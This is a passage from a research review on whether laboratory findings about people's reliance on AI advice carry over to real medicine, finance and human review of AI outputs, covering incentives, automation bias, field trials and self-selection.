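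*Order-constrained inference to supplement experimental data analytics in behavioral economics* (Ludwig, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter) reanalyses a 2021 experiment that shows the danger. In the experiment, 299 people answered four trick questions, either from the original Cognitive Reflection Test, whose answers are easy to find online, or from a reworded version whose answers weren't online. About half of each group earned money for each right answer, and the rest received a fixed bonus.

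| | Fixed bonus | Pay per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions: changed browser tabs | 20% | 34% |
| Original questions: at least two right | 38% | 54% |
| Reworded questions: changed browser tabs | 18% | 21% |
| Reworded questions: at least two right | 42% | 30% |

Paying for right answers raised scores only when people could look the answers up. The data supported lookup alone as the explanation about six times as strongly as greater effort or a combination of the two. This isn't proof, because people may have changed tabs for reasons other than looking up answers. But a researcher using only the original questions might well have concluded that money makes people think more carefully. Rewording the questions offers less protection now, because a chatbot can solve a problem whose answer isn't online.

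A bonus doesn't always cause visible cheating. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), accuracy was only three percentage points higher with a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, too small a difference to suggest widespread use of outside tools. The researchers had repeatedly made participants confirm that they wouldn't use any. But the pilot with the bonus had only 60 participants, so a little cheating could have gone unnoticed. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a much larger test, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They plan to assign about 3,000 people on Prolific to no bonus, a low one or a high one and measure their use of AI. The study is due to end on 31 December 2026.

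Experimenters can make outside help less likely. In the studies reported in *Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency*, strongly worded instructions reduced lookups by about two-thirds. Showing material very briefly, as in the drone experiment, also helps. Supervised sessions are safer when the stakes are large enough to make cheating attractive. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places them among the lower-risk settings.

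### The case for cheap experiments

Despite these problems, cheap online experiments can detect smaller effects than expensive studies of professionals can, because they can recruit more people. If accuracy varies between people as much as in the film experiments, a two-group study of 40 professionals has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 18 percentage points. A study of 2,000 online participants has the same chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 points. A small study of professionals that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that an intervention doesn't work.

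Large samples also make it practical to use realistic error rates. If 1,000 people each judge 20 cases with an AI that errs on 2% of them, they will see about 400 errors in total, although most participants will see none.

Alekseev and Strobel point out that researchers can tightly control the behaviour of an AI built for a study. A researcher can decide exactly which answers are wrong and how the AI explains them, which is hard to do with a commercial product. This control is most valuable for testing a mechanism.

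Paying more may also change little. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an accuracy bonus worth an hour's pay didn't help people who had AI assistance either. And online participants are a much better sample than professionals for studying how ordinary people use a chatbot for everyday decisions.

The main risk is relying almost exclusively on small-bonus online experiments. When most studies recruit the same kind of participant, researchers can't tell from consistent results what all the studies miss. For example, researchers could test dozens of interventions on laypeople who follow AI too readily, then recommend the most successful ones to professionals who don't follow it enough.

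Alekseev and Strobel recommend combining designs when no single one fits the question. A researcher could use a large online sample to find out which interventions work and why, then test the best ones on professionals, using the kind of cases they handle at work. A few dozen professionals can confirm only a large effect, so it makes sense to save the second test for interventions that had a large effect online.

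## Carrying results over to medicine

Experiments with doctors usually use scans or case notes from past patients. The participants have the right skills and the task resembles their normal work, but no patient's treatment depends on their answers. Several studies have examined how much this matters by comparing how radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in a test. These studies measured accuracy rather than reliance, so they are only indirect evidence about AI advice.

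### The same mammograms in two settings

The best-known comparison is *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008). Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen there. Each read 300 cases, in sessions of 20 to 60. The researchers included many more abnormal cases than a screening clinic would see. They told the radiologists this but not the number, and asked them to rate each case as they would in ordinary screening.

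The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01). Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, note that both sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) were higher in the clinic. If radiologists had simply become readier to raise the alarm in the laboratory because no woman would suffer from a false one, they would have caught more cancers there than in the clinic.

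One possible reason is that a mistake in the clinic can harm a patient and the doctor's reputation, so it is worth spending another minute on a doubtful image. Boone and colleagues mention the lack of clinical consequences as a possible explanation, but found no research that had tested it. They also suggest that the radiologists may have been tired, because research readings are often done outside normal working hours.

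Some of the "laboratory effect" may also come from taking away a decision aid. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, only in the clinic.

Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in the test and the clinic where they could. Ten Australian readers of screening mammograms each reread 200 cases from their own past work. When they could see the woman's earlier mammograms, their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is close to the 0.77 for other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions. If anything, the ten readers did slightly better in the test than in the clinic.

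The choice of cases may explain that improvement. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed. If the researchers met that target, every reader's clinical sensitivity on those cases would be 50%, however good the reader normally was. Other readers had spotted the missed cancers, so a second look would probably catch some of them even if the reader took no more care than before.

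Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, asked whether the radiologists who do best on a test also do best with patients. They gave test sets to 83 American radiologists, who received up to eight free continuing education credits as a reward. On difficult sets with 15 cancers, the correlation between test and clinical performance was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

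Chance partly explains why these correlations were weak, since catching one more cancer out of 15 raises a radiologist's sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. But chance should matter less with 30 cancers, where the correlations were even weaker. A hospital therefore shouldn't use a short test to decide which of its radiologists rely on AI too much, even if the test describes the group's average well.

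Making disease more common can also change behaviour. In a 1996 study that Boone and colleagues describe, six doctors caught 60% of blood clots in the lungs when a fifth of the scans showed clots, and 75% when three-fifths did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer in an experiment on AI support, whereas only about seven in 1,000 screened women have it. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of images may be much more willing to accept an AI's warning than one who expects it in one in 150.

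### Advice that was deliberately wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

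| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These differences are larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably helped. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. The readers also departed from right suggestions about a fifth of the time, so the experiment found some underreliance as well as overreliance.

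*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, which is too few to show that experience fully protects against automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were clearly susceptible to it.

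Training doesn't seem to fully protect doctors from faulty AI advice either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases with faulty recommendations, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

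Mistakes in these experiments harmed no patients. The doctors might have checked more carefully if a patient had been at risk, but they might also have been busier and more tired.

### Paying doctors for accuracy

When researchers do pay clinicians for accuracy, the amounts can be as small as those for crowd workers. In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), 23 medical students and seven resident physicians chose which scans to order for 50 simulated patients, some of them with a language model's help. Each received $50, and the more accurate half of each group received another $10. If careful work raised someone's chance of finishing in the top half from 40% to 60%, it would earn them an extra $2 on average, or 4 cents per patient, which few doctors would find worth much effort.

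*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants prescribed medicines for imaginary patients, first alone and then with AI advice. Some participants received flat pay, and others faced a pay penalty for wrong answers. Before the advice, 41% of prescriptions were exactly right in the flat-pay group and 48% in the penalty group (p = 0.014). After the advice, the gap had disappeared (p = 0.969).

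The AI must have helped the flat-pay group more, by roughly seven percentage points, because that group started lower and finished at the same level. An experiment with flat pay alone would have overstated how much AI helps people who lose money for mistakes. This fits the idea that AI advice partly replaces effort better-paid participants would have made anyway. The estimate is imprecise, though. If the second comparison was as precise as the first, the gap after the advice could have been up to about six points in either direction.

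The obvious next step is to vary pay among practising doctors, and the plan for one large radiology experiment included this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays. The registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, lists three things to be randomised: whether the radiologist saw the AI's prediction, whether they saw the patient's history, and whether they were paid for accuracy.

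The paper's main findings concern the first two. The patient's history improved performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of data from 227 of the radiologists, reports their accuracy as 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

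Neither result shows whether an accuracy bonus made radiologists give the AI more weight. The model of effort and dislike that explained some of the earlier experiments predicts an increase only if the radiologists believed the AI was more accurate but were reluctant to use it. If they had instead misjudged how much new information it gave them, a bonus would have made them more careful without correcting the misjudgment.

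### Years of real scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. Radiologists agreed with 84% of these alerts and with 97% of the AI's negative results.

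Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year but 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the alerts were usually right or had become less critical. If the alerts were equally reliable in both years, the radiologists must have rejected too many at first or accepted too many later. Changes to the software or the mix of patients could also have contributed to the drop.

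The lives at stake were the same in both years, so higher stakes can't explain the change. At best, an experiment that lasts an afternoon resembles the first weeks with a new system. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists neglect AI might be accurate for the first year of use but no longer hold by the second.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a Kenyan study in which patients' health depended on the decisions, and clinicians still often ignored the AI. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave about half of 106 clinicians a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool checked their notes during a visit and showed green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for safety-critical ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then continue without changing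 anything.

The tool also ran for the other clinicians, with its alerts hidden. Penda could therefore see how often clinicians would have corrected the problem behind a red alert anyway, which acceptance rates normally don't measure. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits "in red" than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so the small difference looks like underreliance.

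Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling each one how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits left in red fell substantially. The ranking gave clinicians a reputational stake in responding to the alerts, but the drop can't all be attributed to it, because around the same time Penda also made the tool faster, adjusted its thresholds and persuaded clinicians to write their notes during visits rather than afterwards. The ranking also rewarded clinicians for resolving the AI's alerts, which amounts to rewarding good care only when the AI is right.

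Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool judged 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits). The judges saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

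The MASAI trial in Sweden measured a more convincing outcome, the number of cancers found. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI selected mammograms for a second reading and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that the whole arrangement worked, but it doesn't show how often radiologists followed wrong marks, or how much of the benefit came from the marks rather than from how the AI allocated second readings.

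### What an override means

The 84% agreement rate in the lung study is hard to compare with reliance rates from experiments, because an experimenter knows which advice is wrong and a hospital often doesn't. Suppose 150 of 1,000 scans show a clot and the AI finds 132 of them. That is 88%, the average in an earlier review of such systems. The best possible agreement rate then depends on how often the AI raises false alarms.

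| Clot-free scans that the AI wrongly flags | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that a perfect radiologist would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 132 | 119 | 53% |
| 3% | 132 | about 26 | 84% |

The 14% in the first row comes from the same review. With an AI like that, radiologists who accepted 84% of flags would accept at least 31 wrong flags in every 100. With the better AI in the second row, accepting 84% could be exactly right.

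Later scans don't settle the question. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the new scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan so soon, and they were probably not typical.

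Radiologists can also agree with an AI equally often while using it differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert for a closer look. Those who did so for 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who did so for 45%. Those in between agreed 91% of the time. The 8% group may have been ignoring the alerts, and the 45% group may have been checking them carefully.

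Ignoring alerts can be reasonable when there are too many of them. While testing its tool, Penda found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if the threshold was too low, and a software flaw once caused a string of inappropriate red pop-ups. Participants who see 20 pieces of advice in an experiment have much less reason to stop reading them.

Hospital decisions also often involve several people. In the lung study, a trainee could write the first interpretation before a senior radiologist signed the report. If the trainee follows a wrong alert and the senior radiologist corrects the mistake, the final report shows an override. A trainee who makes the same mistake in an experiment has nobody to correct it.

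### Liability

Doctors also have to consider what happens if they are sued. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality. Their verdicts had no consequences, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but doctors may well expect real jurors to think the same way.

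Suppose a radiologist thinks a flagged clot has only a 10% chance of being real. With an equal reward and penalty for right and wrong answers, as in many experiments, they should reject the flag. But suppose they expect that missing a flagged clot would cost them 20 times as much as a false alarm. If p is the chance that the clot is real, they should accept the flag when

20p > 1 − p

which means when p is above about 5%. The radiologist therefore accepts a flag that they think is probably wrong. This may also be best for the patient if a missed clot is much more dangerous than unnecessary treatment, but fear of a lawsuit could push the threshold lower than the patient's interests justify.

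An experimenter can reproduce this imbalance by making the penalty for a missed clot 20 times the penalty for a false alarm. The experimenter could separate liability from concern for patients by applying the larger penalty only to clots that the AI had flagged. A doctor who cares only about the patient has no reason to treat a missed clot as worse because software flagged it. The accountability experiments with imaginary loan applications suggest that people consider which decisions are easier to defend, but they can't show how much weight doctors give to this.

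### Role-played symptoms and real ones

Patients have their own health at stake, and experimenters can't reproduce that with a bonus. Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, then decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted a language model, and the rest used whatever source they normally would. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the output included a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the group using their usual sources.

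Part of the problem was that people often left out details the model needed. Someone with real symptoms may do better, because they can describe how the pain feels and answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They also have more reason to keep asking. But they may also fix on the most alarming possibility out of fear, or stop at the most comforting one out of denial.

Decisions about seeking care are even harder to role-play. Role-play could exaggerate how readily people follow advice to seek urgent care, because choosing "go to hospital" in a questionnaire takes a second, while going may mean losing a night's sleep or a day's wages. To test this, researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the people who contact a clinic about minor symptoms, have a clinician watch for dangerous advice, and record where everyone goes next. Penda's follow-up calls show that a clinic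 can collect this kind of information, although its patients received the AI's advice only through their clinicians.

### Which laboratory findings held

| Finding in experiments | What happened in real care |
|---|---|
| Doctors neglect useful AI advice | Held at first in Nairobi, then weakened; rejections also fell in the lung study, though some may have been correct |
| AI advice barely improves doctors' accuracy | Did not hold in Nairobi or in Swedish breast screening, where the tasks and tools were different |
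| Doctors often follow wrong advice | Rate unknown, because these studies didn't identify which individual pieces of advice were wrong |
| Experienced doctors resist wrong advice better | Untested; in the lung study, experience had no clear relationship with agreement, but agreement includes right advice |
| Penalties for errors shrink the benefit of AI advice | Untested |
| Chatbots don't help lay people to identify conditions | Untested for people's own symptoms |

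The most important gap is how often doctors follow wrong advice at work. Researchers could measure this by adding test cases to the normal workload. Boone and colleagues mention a proposal to slip abnormal scans with known diagnoses into a radiologist's daily list. A hospital could attach wrong AI advice to some of these scans and right advice to others, and show a random half of the radiologists no advice. The radiologists would agree to the study in advance but wouldn't know which scans were tests, so they would have to treat every scan as a patient's. The software would reveal each test as soon as the radiologist had signed the report, before anyone acted on it.

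## Carrying results over to finance

Investors risk losing money, and experiments can also put money at stake. Participants receive a sum to invest, accept or reject AI advice, and earn more if they choose well. This resembles real investing more closely than test cases resemble a doctor's real decisions. But the sums are tiny, participants rarely risk their own savings, and they learn the result within days rather than decades.

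### The same mistake with small and large sums

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2019), Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues asked 550 working people in Sweden to make 25 investment decisions. In each, they divided 100 kronor (about $11) among assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. A computer then picked one decision at random, and participants received its result plus a guaranteed 100 kronor.

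In one decision, an asset paid 3.60 kronor for each krona invested if a coin landed heads, and another paid 1.20 if it landed tails. Someone who put 20 kronor in the first and 80 in the second would receive 72 kronor on heads or 96 on tails, an average of 84. Moving 20 kronor from the second asset to the first would change these payouts to 144 and 72, an average of 108. The lowest payout is 72 kronor either way, so a participant who ignored advice to switch would give up 24 kronor on average and be no safer.

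That is a loss of 22%. A retirement account would also end up about 22% smaller after 26 years if it grew by 4% a year after inflation instead of 5%. The table compares the two losses, using the participants' average income and a 40-hour week.

| | Experiment | Retirement account |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 100 kronor | 450,000 kronor |
| Average result with the better portfolio | 108 kronor | 1,600,000 kronor |
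| Average result with the worse portfolio | 84 kronor | 1,248,000 kronor |
| Average loss | 24 kronor | 352,000 kronor |
| Time needed to earn that much | 8 minutes | nearly 11 months |

Each decision had only a one in 25 chance of counting, so the 24 kronor at stake amounted to an average loss of about one krona, or 18 seconds' pay. A participant who needed longer than that to find the better portfolio had little financial reason to look for it.

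The size of the sum can also change which choice is sensible. Someone with savings of $100,000 might accept a coin toss to win $11 or lose $10, but refuse one to win $55,000 or lose $50,000. Experiments with small sums may therefore exaggerate how readily people follow advice to take more risk. The guaranteed payment could matter too, since Bizer and colleagues found that fewer people chose a better algorithm when they could lose money.

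Real investors also wait longer to find out whether advice was good, and luck can make good advice look bad or bad advice look good. Suppose an adviser's portfolio earns an average of one percentage point a year more than the investor's own would have, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of five points. The adviser's portfolio will still do worse in about 42% of years, and it has roughly a one in four chance of being behind after ten years. An investor would need to compare the two portfolios for nearly 200 years to have an 80% chance of showing that the advice helped.

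Coin tosses with known odds avoid this problem, because anyone can calculate which portfolio is better. They also remove the uncertainty that might lead a real investor to keep a bad adviser or drop a good one.

### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

After the 25 decisions, Holzmeister and colleagues let participants replace their own choices with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. Of those offered the algorithm, 37.9% delegated. Of those offered a professional who would earn whatever the client earned, 25.9% did, and the share was 16.9% when the professional received a flat fee. The professionals were real analysts, advisers, traders, fund managers and brokers.

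Participants had already done the work before they could delegate, so delegating couldn't save them any effort. Many people hire an adviser partly to avoid that work, so more people might delegate in real life than in the experiment.

The 148 participants who chose to delegate also stated how much they would pay for it, up to 50 kronor. Their offers didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers asked only delegators, so the offers don't show how popular each of the three options was. If delegators in every group had offered 20 kronor on average, the average across everyone in the group, counting non-delegators as zero, would have been 7.6 kronor for the algorithm and 3.4 for the professional on a flat fee.

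Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar rate of delegation. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, participants could hand investment tasks to a robo-adviser, software that chooses investments. It always made the choice with the highest expected payment. According to the working-paper version, participants consulted it in only about 40% of cases, even when they were deciding for other people. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, while Holzmeister and colleagues describe their 38% as algorithm appreciation because even fewer people delegated to professionals. The findings are compatible because most people kept the decision for themselves, but those willing to give it up could still prefer an algorithm to a person.

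Germann and Merkle (2023) let investors tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an algorithm and found no strong preference. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that those investors cared mainly about returns.

When Holzmeister and colleagues asked about real investments, participants reported delegating more to professionals than to algorithms (average ratings of 3.4 and 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 10), the reverse of what they did in the experiment. Most of them may never have had the chance to use an investment algorithm. Participants were also told that the experiment's algorithm "maximizes your expected profit" at the chosen level of risk, which no real adviser can promise. People who delegated in the experiment were slightly more likely to report doing so in real life, with correlations of about 0.15.

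In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in the branches of a large German savings bank, giving customers money to invest in personal loans. After making their initial choices, customers saw advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say. Here too, customers favoured human involvement, following the banker's advice more closely than the AI's, especially on riskier loans.

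Some customers did not know that an AI had contributed to the banker's advice, and they followed it about as much as those who knew. A banker's involvement therefore seems to have mattered more than the combination of banker and AI. The bankers had changed some of the AI's recommendations without lowering their average quality, so customers who relied more on the advice also ended up better off.

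The Swedish and German results don't directly contradict each other, because one experiment replaced a person with an algorithm and the other added a person to an AI. But they show that it would be risky to predict from a laboratory experiment whether a bank's customers will prefer a human adviser. The customers in the bank experiment were investing the researchers' money, so even that experiment doesn't show how they would treat their own savings.

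### Paying too much for a forecast

People may also value an algorithm's advice more than it is worth. Hanaki and colleagues asked 311 students in Osaka to look at charts of share prices and predict each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. Students then stated how much they would pay for advice, up to 10 points per forecast, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The table shows the results for the first ten charts. The last two columns cover only forecasts for which students bought advice.

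| Source of advice | Average offer, in points | Average weight of advice | Change in score before paying for advice | Change after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.0 | about 0.8 | +0.1 | −3.1 |
| Financial analysts | 4.2 | about 0.8 | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| Other students | 3.0 | 0.57 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Students offered the most for the advice that helped them least. But nobody had told them how accurate each source was, so their first offers don't show that they reasoned badly. Share prices are also very hard to predict a month ahead, and luck may have decided which source did best on ten charts.

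Overpaying also cost the students very little. A point was worth 6 yen, but the researchers paid for only one of four sets of forecasts, so its average value was 1.5 yen. Losing 3.1 points therefore cost about 5 yen, or three US cents. Much as in the flat-payoff problem, the students had almost no financial reason to correct their offers.

In a second experiment, 201 students made 20 forecasts. After each one, they saw how accurate the advice had been and whether it was worth its price, even if they hadn't bought it. Their offers for advice fell by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points over the 20 rounds, but they still overpaid. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer improved their forecasts, partly because their own first attempts had become more accurate. They also gave the algorithm's advice less weight (about 0.6) than the analysts' (0.7 to 0.8), a difference that did not appear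 in the first experiment.

A point was now worth 60 yen, but the researchers paid for only one of 40 forecasts, so its average value was still 1.5 yen. The experiment suggests that detailed feedback doesn't stop people from overpaying when the stakes are tiny, but it can't show whether they would be more careful about a real adviser's fee. A 1% fee on the retirement account in the earlier example would start at 4,500 kronor a year, which is a much stronger reason to compare prices. But an investor would find it much harder to tell whether the advice was worth the money.

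### Following a portfolio from a chatbot

The 400 participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* were South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their own workplace pensions. The experiment gave them a similar decision, in which they divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. They then saw a portfolio that one of two OpenAI models had produced in spring 2024, and chose again. One model's portfolio had an expected return 3.1 percentage points higher than the other's, but its returns also varied much more.

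The two groups' final choices differed by 37% of the gap between the two recommended portfolios (95% interval, 30% to 43%), which is a measure of how much the advice mattered. About four in five participants changed their portfolio, and most of those moved roughly halfway to the recommendation. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

This partial adjustment doesn't show that people relied on the AI too little, because neither portfolio was right for everyone. But some of the resistance may have come from a mistaken belief. About 27% of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. Those who believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the advice.

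Participants' bonus, at most about $22, depended on a simulation that ran to age 60, but they received it within days. A bad choice could not make them poorer in retirement.

The experiment also made the advice unusually easy to follow. Everyone had to enter a new set of percentages after seeing the recommendation, whether they followed it or not. On a real account, doing nothing preserves the old portfolio. If only one account holder in five made a change, and those who did responded like the average participant, the 37% would shrink to about 7%. Larger stakes could have the opposite effect by giving people more reason to act.

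Real chatbot users may not all get the same advice. When the researchers gave each model the same prompt 100 times, the most common portfolio appeared 32 times for one model and 16 times for the other. They showed participants only the most common one. Newer models may be more consistent, but the advice may still vary because people ask about their own circumstances and continue the conversation.

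A conversation may not make advice more persuasive, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, talking to ChatGPT or another person didn't change people's donations, but that is only indirect evidence about investing.

### Investors who choose to take advice

Evidence from real accounts comes mostly from robo-advisers. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* summarises several studies of them. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, and that investors who had been poorly diversified gained more. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that a robo-adviser in employee savings plans made people pay more attention to their investments and trade more.

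Such studies have to deal with self-selection, because people who sign up for an adviser usually differ from those who don't. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers. Half have badly diversified portfolios that earn 3% a year, and half have good ones that earn 5%. A robo-adviser would raise the badly diversified portfolios to 5% and leave the others unchanged. If 10% of the customers with bad portfolios sign up and 40% of those with good ones do, a researcher could calculate three different effects:

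| Comparison | Apparent or actual gain per year |
|---|---|
| Customers who signed up compared with those who didn't | 1.2 points |
| Actual gain for customers who signed up | 0.4 points |
| Average gain if every customer used the adviser | 1.0 points |

Comparing users with non-users gives an estimate three times the true benefit to users, because most users were already good investors. Yet the true benefit to users is less than half the benefit the adviser could bring to the whole bank. Comparing customers' returns before and after they signed up would give the right answer of 0.4 in this example. It would overestimate the benefit if people tended to sign up after an unusually bad year, since their returns would probably have improved anyway.

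The example assumes that the people who need advice most are the least likely to get it. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) found this pattern in investors' demand for unbiased advice from an algorithm. But in Holzmeister and colleagues' experiment, people who made worse investment decisions were more likely to delegate to the algorithm. One possible reason is that the experiment offered everyone the algorithm at the end of the task, whereas a real investor has to notice an offer and decide to pursue it.

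Participants in experiments also self-select to some extent. Holzmeister and colleagues invited 8,215 people from the general working population, and fewer than 7% completed the study. People who volunteer for 45 minutes of investment decisions may be more interested in finance than those who don't.

The random prices in Hanaki and colleagues' experiments suggest one way to deal with self-selection among users. About half of the students who offered 5 points for advice drew a low enough price to receive it, and which students did was random. Comparing the two halves would give a fair estimate of how the advice affected people who valued it that much. A bank could do something similar by offering its customers random discounts on a robo-adviser.

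### Comparing the laboratory with real accounts

Many people change their investments after algorithmic advice, both in the laboratory and in the field, but the results are less consistent on whether the change helps. The Korean employees took more or less risk depending on the advice they saw, with no detectable improvement in returns relative to risk, whereas Rossi and Utkus found such an improvement among robo-advice users. The results may differ because a robo-adviser can manage a portfolio for years, while the employees saw a single recommendation.

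The results also do not show a consistent preference between people and algorithms. Participants in Sweden delegated more to an algorithm but reported delegating more to professionals in real life, and the German customers preferred advice that involved a banker.

Effect sizes are even harder to compare, because laboratory studies measure how far people move towards a recommendation, while the field studies measure diversification, returns or trading. For example, a weight of advice of 0.8 on a share-price forecast can't be converted into a change in somebody's pension.

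None of these studies compares how similar investors respond to the same advice with experimental money and with their own savings. A pension provider could make this comparison by randomly dividing its customers into three groups. One would receive a chatbot's recommendation for their real account, another would receive the same kind of recommendation in a paid experiment that starts with a copy of their real portfolio, and the third would receive no recommendation. After three months, the provider could compare how much of the recommended change had appeared in each group's portfolios. It wouldn't need to wait decades for the returns, because the experiment would test only whether people follow the advice.

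The provider should count everyone who was offered a recommendation, including those who never opened it, to avoid comparing keen investors with everyone else. This requires a much larger study. If an ordinary two-group study would need 126 participants, but only a fifth of customers respond to an offer, the average effect is a fifth as large and the study needs about 3,100 participants. A study of that size would be expensive in a laboratory, but a large pension provider already has enough customers.

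## Carrying results over to human oversight of AI

Investors who follow bad advice lose their own money, but when someone overseeing an AI system misses a serious error, most of the harm falls on a customer or the public. A reviewer might approve an AI's loan decisions, check its answers for factual errors or watch what an AI agent does on a company's computers. Most of what reviewers see is fine, so they rarely find a problem.

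### What a missed error costs the reviewer and everyone else

Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, and checking a case always reveals any problem but takes effort the reviewer values at £1. Missing a bad case costs the reviewer £50, perhaps through a lost bonus, and society £100,000.

| | Reviewer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of missing a bad case | £50 | £100,000 |
| Value of checking one case | 5p | £100 |
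| Value after subtracting £1 of effort | −95p | £99 |

In the trade-off between effort and stakes described earlier, the reviewer now bears the effort while other people bear most of the loss. A reviewer who considers only their own interests will therefore approve everything without checking it. Telling them exactly how reliable the AI is won't help, because they would do the same even if they already knew.

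Checking would be worthwhile for the reviewer only if a miss cost them more than £1,000, a penalty that few employees would accept. An employer could instead plant test errors. If 20 cases in every 1,000 contained a planted error, and missing one also cost the reviewer £50, each check would be worth about £1.05 to them.

Small bonuses may therefore be more realistic in experiments on oversight than in those on medicine. If an AI is wrong half the time and a correct answer pays 10p, checking is worth at most 5p per case, the same as for this reviewer. But real reviewers may also care about the people they protect. A reviewer who gives a stranger's loss 1% of the weight of their own would value a check at £1.05 and would check every case.

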